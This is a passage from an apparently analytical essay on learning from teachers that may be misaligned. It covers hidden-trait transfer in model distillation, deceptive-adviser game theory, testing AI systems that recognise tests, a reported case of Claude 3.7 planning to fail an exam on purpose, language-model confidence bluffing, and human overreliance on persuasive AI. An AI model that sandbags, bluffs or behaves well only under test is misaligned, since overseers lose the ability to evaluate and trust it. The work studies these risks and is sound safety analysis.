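A student can learn a skill from its teacher without picking up an unwanted trait, at least when the trait is a love of owls. It isn't clear that the same training would prevent the student from picking up an aim such as earning referral fees.

One reason for doubt is that a student that picks up an animal preference may partly be learning to use the animal's name more often. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) studied students that learn from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next words. A teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability everywhere, even in text unrelated to animals. Leaving 43 spellings of animal names out of the training loss reduced transfer drastically, though not to zero, because much of what the student would otherwise learn is that a particular word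 is likely.

This could explain why the preference for owls, wolves and elephants passed readily from Qwen to Llama, while the 14 hidden traits passed poorly to a smaller Llama. Prasanna and colleagues acknowledge that training may have made the animal more salient to their students without making them prefer it more. An aim like favouring one insurer's patients can't be reduced to one word, so it may be harder to pass on between unrelated models. It may also be harder to block between related models, because leaving out a few words wouldn't stop it.

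The harmful-advice teachers have traits more like real misalignment, and the 14 secret-keeping models are closer still, because their traits are complex and they don't readily reveal them. But in both cases researchers had added the trait with a short round of extra training, and the student usually started from the same model the teacher had been trained from. This is close to the case the theorem describes, so these experiments probably show transfer under the easiest conditions. A teacher that became misaligned during months of training would differ much more from any student a developer had available, unless the developer had kept an earlier version of the teacher.

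On present evidence, whether a complex trait passes depends most on whether the teacher and student share an origin. It depends less on how much of the teacher's probabilities the student sees, how many different examples there are, and how much freedom the task leaves the teacher. Deleting visibly bad examples has made little difference in any of these experiments. The hospital would be safer if it chose a student from an unrelated family, trained it on text alone and repeated a small set of examples. It should still compare the result with a student trained by a teacher it trusts.

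No experiment has yet used a teacher that is both highly skilled and seriously misaligned. Prasanna and colleagues wanted to use broadly misaligned teachers in their mathematics experiment, but the ones they trained had lost too much mathematical ability to teach the subject, so they used teachers that had a preference for owls instead.

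## Whether learners can tell a misleading teacher from an honest one

A learner who recognised a misleading teacher in time could stop listening before the teacher did much harm. To do this, she has to notice that an answer is wrong and work out whether the teacher made a mistake or meant to mislead her. She also has to unlearn what the teacher has already taught her. Economists have mostly studied how to infer a teacher's intentions, while most experiments with people have measured whether participants notice errors.

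### A good record can belong to an enemy

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled someone deciding whether to trust a person who may be a friend or an enemy, when only that person's actions can show which. People become credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, so an enemy has a reason to tell the truth for a while and exploit that trust later.

A two-round example shows when this pays. In each round, the user faces a yes-or-no question. If she follows the teacher's answer, she wins the stake when the answer is true and loses it when it is false, and if she ignores the teacher she gets nothing. She learns the right answer after each round. The first question is worth 1 point and the second 10. A friend always tells the truth, while an enemy gains whatever she loses and loses whatever she gains. She starts with a probability α that the teacher is a friend.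 By Bayes' rule:

> probability of a friend after a true answer = α / (α + (1 − α) × t)

Here t is the probability that an enemy would tell the truth in the first round. An enemy that lies in that round wins 1 point, but the learner then knows it is an enemy and it wins nothing more. An enemy that tells the truth first loses 1 point, then lies and wins 10. It therefore always tells the truth first, so t is 1. If α is 0.6, the formula gives 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6, so a true first answer leaves the learner no more confident that the teacher is a friend. She still follows the second answer, because a friend is more likely than an enemy, and there is a 40% chance that she loses 10 points.

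If the learner initially gives the teacher only a 0.3 probability (α) of being a friend, an enemy can't gain by always telling the truth in the first round, because she would still think it was probably an enemy and wouldn't rely on its second answer. In equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth in the first round with probability 3/7, so after a true answer she thinks the teacher is equally likely to be a friend or an enemy. The first answer is then true 60% of the time, so she gains by following it even though the teacher is more likely to be an enemy. If there were only one question, the answer would be worthless to her, because the enemy is useful in the first round only when it hopes to deceive her in a second.

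The user can expose an enemy sooner if she controls the stakes. An enemy that waits gives up a win in the first round and takes a loss of the same size, so it waits only if the second stake is more than double the first. Suppose α is 0.6 again and she can divide the same 11 points into stakes of 4 and 7. An enemy now does better by lying at once. The user loses 4 points to an enemy and wins all 11 from a friend, for an average of 5, compared with 3 under the original stakes. In a longer series, she could nearly double the stakes each round without giving an enemy a reason to wait. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) also found that stakes rise over time when the potential conflict of interest is large, in a game where the receiver knows how large the conflict is.

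This protection is weaker against a teacher that has no reason to avoid helping. The referral system that earns fees loses nothing by giving good advice to a patient who brings no fee, so it would put off lying whenever a later lie was worth more than a present one. The protection also requires the user to see the right answer after each round, because otherwise she can't catch a lie.

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies a user who is unsure of the ability, as well as the honesty, of her teacher, an AI agent. She can do a task herself or pay the agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent knows its chance of success, reports high or low confidence, and collects the fee even if it fails. The paper proves that honest reporting can't be an equilibrium. If she believed every report, she would blame bad luck when the agent failed after a confident report,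 so the agent could overstate its confidence without hurting its reputation for honesty. She also sees the agent's results only when she hires it, so it can sometimes protect its record by talking her out of hiring it.

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that this bluffing eliminated 68% of the user's possible gains from delegating. Missing information in the model's reports accounted for 71% of that loss, so even a user who knew exactly how the model bluffed would lose about 48% of the possible gains. The researchers had given the model a reason to bluff, so we can't infer from these results how often ordinary assistants do it.

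### Tests that look like the real task

A user could stage fake decisions to see how the AI behaves, rather than wait for it to betray them. But a misaligned AI that recognises the tests will pass them and then pursue its own goals on the real task. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) therefore considers a user who can make the tests look exactly like the real task and erase the AI's memory after each test.

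Suppose a hospital will use a referral system only if it behaves well in all N tests. A misaligned system gets R points if the hospital uses it and it behaves badly, loses 1 point if the hospital uses it and it behaves well, and gets nothing if the hospital rejects it. It can't tell which situation it is in, so it has to choose one probability p of behaving well and apply it everywhere. It chooses p to maximise:

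> p^N × [(1 − p) × R − p]

The first factor is the system's chance of passing every test, and the second is its expected payoff if the hospital then uses it. The best choice is p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). With R at 9 and a single test, p is 0.45, so the system passes 45% of the time. With 10 tests, it behaves well in each one 82% of the time but passes all of them only 13% of the time. With 50 tests, it passes them all about 0.2% of the time. Chen and colleagues call this the *screening* effect. There is also a *disciplining* effect, because a system that passes still behaves well most of the time in real use.

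A hospital may even prefer to use a misaligned system that it has disciplined. If R is 9, the system will accept behaving well up to 90% of the time, since above that it would be better off without the hospital's approval. The hospital could run very many tests and approve any system that behaves well in at least 89% of them. A misaligned system would then behave well slightly more than 89% of the time, both in the tests and afterwards. This is worthwhile if a good decision helps the hospital about as much as a bad one harms it, but not if the bad decisions kill patients.

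The hospital has to commit to this rule in advance. Otherwise, if it stood to gain from using even a system it knew to be misaligned, it would be tempted to approve the system whatever the tests showed, and the system would have no incentive to behave well. Screening needs no such commitment, as long as the hospital can erase the system's memory. If it can't, it could choose the number of tests at random so that the system doesn't know whether it is still being tested, but it would have to commit to using the system from the chosen day even if it had learned nothing from the tests. Chen and colleagues prove that without this commitment, testing a system that remembers its past is no better than deciding without tests.

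More tests don't always improve the chance of catching a misaligned system. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and then uses it 10,000 times. The company starts with a 50% probability that the assistant is misaligned. A misaligned assistant wants to plant security flaws once it is in use and, unlike the misaligned system in the hospital example, loses nothing by writing good code. The table shows what follows from these assumptions.

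| How a misaligned assistant behaves | Chance it passes every test | Probability it is misaligned, given that it passed | Average number of flaws in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants flaws at a fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Chooses its rate but can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

In the second row, the assistant plants a flaw in about one in 1,000 tasks. If the company ran 10,000 tests instead, the assistant would plant a flaw in one in 10,000 tasks and still pass 37% of the time. The extra tests would reduce the harm without making the company more likely to catch the assistant.

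Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested. In an early example that Kovařík and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.7 planned to fail a biology exam because a high score would block its release, then guessed that someone was testing its ethics and answered correctly. How much this weakens testing depends on which clues the system sees. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still expose almost every misaligned system if every clue it could see in real use also has some minimum chance of appearing in each test. That condition fails if the hospital tests its referral system only on old records and real patients sometimes mention a drug that came out last week. The system could behave perfectly until it sees the drug's name, and no number of old records would expose it.

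Realistic tests don't remove the problem of informed oversight either. Kovařík and colleagues point out that if a misaligned system can serve its own aims with work that looks good to the evaluator, it never has a reason to do the task honestly, even in a test.

### Deferring on the strength of a record

For some of the questions on which people most want an AI's advice, nobody has answers to test it against. The forum post *Training AI to do alignment research* argues that a developer could still have good reason to defer to an AI on these questions. It responds to a worry that Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, two writers on AI risk, have raised about plans to automate safety research. Their worry is that if people don't know how to do the research, they can't grade it well, and an AI trained on their grades will repeat their errors in more convincing language.

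The post proposes that people grade how the AI reasons, for instance how it changes its mind in response to new evidence. They would do this on subjects they have no strong opinions about, such as the effect of student-loan policy on university enrolment. The developers would then test the AI on questions whose answers they had kept out of its training data. If the data stopped in 2020, they would check whether the AI could forecast later events better than people did and discover the key results that researchers found after 2020. An AI that could do this would probably reach better conclusions than its developers, so they should take its advice on questions they couldn't check.

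A record like this is strong evidence of an AI's ability but weak evidence of its aims. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the AI is able and aligned, a 10% chance that it is able and misaligned, and a 50% chance that it isn't able. Any able AI would do well on the held-out questions, and one that wasn't able would have a 1% chance of doing so. After a good result, the probability that the AI is able and aligned rises from 40% to 79%, and the probability that it is able and misaligned rises from 10% to 20%. The test nearly rules out that the AI isn't able, but the odds that it is aligned rather than misaligned are still four to one if it is able.

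Critics in the comments also doubted that good work on checkable questions would carry over to other questions, because an AI could notice whether it was doing original research or answering something people already knew how to grade. To prevent this, the developer would have to withhold so much knowledge that the AI might be a poor researcher. Another commenter said the real danger was work with faults so subtle that it was hard to tell from good work. He found language models hard to use for mathematics because finding such mistakes seemed to take longer than doing the work himself.

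The post accepts that its plan fails if the AI is "egregiously misaligned", for example if it already cares mainly about getting high scores or gaining power. Its argument applies to AIs that mostly try to do their job, as most people do. Human experts also flatter their employers a little and have mixed motives, yet groups of them often correct each other's mistakes over time. If the AIs are no worse than this, the developer loses nothing by relying on them instead of human researchers. Several AIs with slightly different training could also watch one another for signs that their aims were changing.

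One critic answered that people have long experience of how human motives change, but no such experience with AI. He also pointed out that any AI trained not to look misaligned will not look misaligned. The comparison with human experts is a fair reply to anyone who demands certainty, since nobody can check everything a human expert says either. However, it applies only once the developer has some reason besides the AI's good record to think that it isn't seriously misaligned.

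Developers can also get a lot of help from an AI without deferring to it. One participant in the discussion thought that AIs that could carry out week-long machine-learning tasks, but had no interesting ideas of their own, might speed up safety work five to ten times. A critic replied that the hard part was understanding intelligence, and that such tasks were probably a much smaller part of the work. The distinction Herrmann and colleagues draw also applies here. A record of good forecasts supports relying on the next forecast more than it supports handing over a company's research plan.

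### How children judge their teachers

Developmental psychologists have studied how children decide whom to believe. Koenig and Harris (2005) had preschool children listen to one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them incorrectly. When the two adults later gave different names for an object the children had never seen, four-year-olds preferred the name from the adult who had been right. Three-year-olds didn't do this reliably, though they preferred someone who knew the names to someone who admitted not knowing them. The familiar objects served as trusted evidence because the children already knew their names.

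Children also draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. Bonawitz and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions. When an adult taught them one function, the children explored the toy less and discovered fewer of the others than children who hadn't been taught. Like the teacher-aware learner, the taught children seem to have assumed that a helpful teacher chose what to show them, so a teacher could hide one function by confidently teaching another.

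Slightly older children can correct for this once they have caught a teacher leaving things out. Gweon and colleagues (2014) found that six- and seven-year-olds rated a teacher who demonstrated one of a toy's several functions lower than a teacher who demonstrated the only function of a different toy. They also explored a new toy more widely when the teacher demonstrating it had previously left functions out. If the children had known only what the teacher showed them about the first toy, they would have had no reason to rate the teacher lower.

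Shafto and colleagues (2012) modeled a learner who jointly infers what a teacher knows and whether it wants to help. In a simplified version with yes-or-no questions, suppose the learner starts with a 60% chance that the teacher knows the answers and helps, a 10% chance that it knows them and always lies, and a 30% chance that it is guessing. One wrong answer rules out the helpful expert and leaves a 60% chance of a guesser and a 40% chance of a liar. After four wrong answers in a row, the chance of a liar rises to 84%, because a guesser has only a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four wrong.

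The result depends heavily on what the learner assumed at the start. If she began by thinking there was only a 1% chance that the teacher was a liar, four wrong answers would raise that to just 35%, and she would still think the teacher was probably ignorant. Shafto and colleagues explain the difference between three- and four-year-olds as a change in their starting assumptions about how helpful other people are. A teacher that lies only when it matters is harder to identify whatever the learner assumed, because it never produces a run of wrong answers.

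### Noticing that an AI is wrong

Adults get much worse at judging an AI's reliability when nobody tells them the right answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got only 47% right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually a language model, for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the model argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The researchers measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

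| Feedback after each conversation | Model had always been right | Model had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the right answer | 67% | 21% |
| Participants didn't see it | 38% | 48% |

People quickly learned which models to ignore when they got feedback, but without it, a model that had been wrong every time was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. Trust in the models tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In one of the four experiments, participants relied on the model 83% of the time and on human advisors 65% of the time.

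The first experiment, with 123 students who received feedback, also tested what happens when a model with a perfect record then argues for a false answer. On average, these models moved people's confidence 46 points towards the false answer, close to the 45-point average for true and false answers combined. Only 24 people faced such a model, so the estimate is rough, but it gives no sign that they noticed anything wrong. Across all four experiments, arguing for the truth made models more persuasive only when people were already very confident of their own answers.

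People would need feedback less if they could recognise bad arguments, but language models are very good at arguing. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, conversations with a model were much more persuasive than a plain statement of its answer. Flattery was the tactic most often associated with success, and people who enjoy effortful thinking were the most resistant. Being able to question the teacher may therefore make a learner easier to mislead, unless she can also check the answers.

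Some people don't check an answer even when they could do so in a minute. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people in Britain and the United States questions about short online videos. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant with access to the videos. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, then gave plausible but wrong answers more than 90% of the time in the third, as an enemy in Sobel's model might.

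People in the deceived group who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video got only about 20% of these questions right. People without an AI who had skipped the relevant part of a longer video got about half right. Those in the deceived group who had watched it were only 5 to 9 percentage points less accurate than people without an AI. Participants chose what to watch, so those who watched the relevant part may have done better partly because they were more careful in general. In the third round, people in the deceived group still gave 45% of their answers without watching the relevant part when the videos lasted less than a minute, and 60% when they lasted up to five minutes.

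Participants were about equally confident whether they had a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none, averaging around 4.5 out of 5. Skipping the video was also a reasonable habit to form in the first two rounds, since people who skipped it with a helpful assistant were only 5 to 8 points less accurate than those who watched. A user who decides how much to check based on past results will check least just before a teacher with a perfect record starts misleading her.

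### Recognising an intention to mislead

Noticing errors is enough to make a user stop following a model's advice, but it doesn't tell her whether the model is mistaken or trying to mislead her. If it is only ignorant about physics, she can still use it for history, but if it is lying, it may be answering history questions correctly to win her trust. The studies by Jones and by Møller measured whether people followed false advice, which people can reject without suspecting deception.

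People may misjudge an AI's aims even when it isn't trying to hide them. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports evidence from a laboratory experiment that people expect an AI to choose as a human would, and also as they themselves would. It also analyzes how these biases can distort the decision to delegate to an AI when studying a problem takes effort.

For example, suppose a user's loss is the square of the distance between the action taken and her ideal action. The AI will choose an action 2 units from her ideal, so delegating will lose her 4 points. She could study the problem and choose for herself, but the effort would lose her 3 points. If she wrongly believes that the AI shares half of what makes her preferences unusual, she expects a distance of 1 unit and a loss of 1 point, so she delegates. Because she never studies the problem, she may never find out that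 the AI chose badly for her.

A model's explanations don't establish its intent either, because they can leave out the real reason for an answer. How well people can recognise an AI that means to mislead them is still mostly unknown. Jones and colleagues found high initial trust, which is consistent with a strong assumption that AI advisers are helpful. In Shafto's model, that assumption makes a learner slow to suspect a liar.

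### After the teacher has gone

A user who dismisses a misleading adviser can still be worse off for having relied on it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which people solved problems with an AI's help and then without it. In the second experiment, one group worked through 11 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, then solved three more alone. The other group did all 14 without AI. Because losing a sidebar might itself be distracting, the second group had one too, which showed solutions they had already seen and disappeared at the same point. People who had used the AI gave up more easily and did worse on their own. The researchers weren't trying to mislead anyone, so a learner can become less independent even with a good teacher.

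This matters for safety because a learner would rely on her own ability to catch the next false answer. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether information was true. They did much better while they could talk to an AI, but their accuracy on new items straight after talking to it fell by 7.7 percentage points from one measurement to the next. Their accuracy at the start of each session fell more slowly, by 3.5 points. This partial recovery between sessions suggests that some of the drop was tiredness or short-term dependence on the AI. After four weeks of practice with a persuasive and helpful AI, they were no better at spotting falsehoods alone.

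A warning about errors may help learners keep thinking for themselves. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 165 students who had common misconceptions about Newtonian mechanics. The researchers presented the AI as a fellow student and told the students it could get up to 40% of questions wrong. Students who discussed their misconceptions with it scored 10.5 percentage points higher than a control group on a test afterwards. Their normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement they achieved, was more than 20 points higher. The researchers found initial evidence that the improvement didn't depend on whether the AI had been correct.

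This is the most hopeful result for learners with an unreliable teacher, but it has two limits. The control group talked about the history of physics, so the trial doesn't show that a fallible AI teaches better than an accurate one, or that the warning caused the gain. The AI's errors also weren't intended to mislead anyone. A teacher that chose its errors could reinforce misconceptions students already found convincing, and a student who argued with it might become more certain of them.

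Learners who discover that a teacher was dishonest may still believe what it taught them. Møller and colleagues told participants at the end of the experiment that the AI might have deceived them, but didn't test whether they then gave up the false answers. Similarly, the trainee nurse might keep the threshold of 0.31 that she learned from her teacher's two examples, even after discovering that the teacher earned a fee for every referral.

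If the hospital's files confirm both labels, she can keep the examples but should stop using their midpoint as her threshold, because the teacher chose them to put it there. If she can't confirm the labels, she should discard the examples too. She can do either only if she remembers the lessons, and after a year on the ward she may remember only that she refers people above 0.31.
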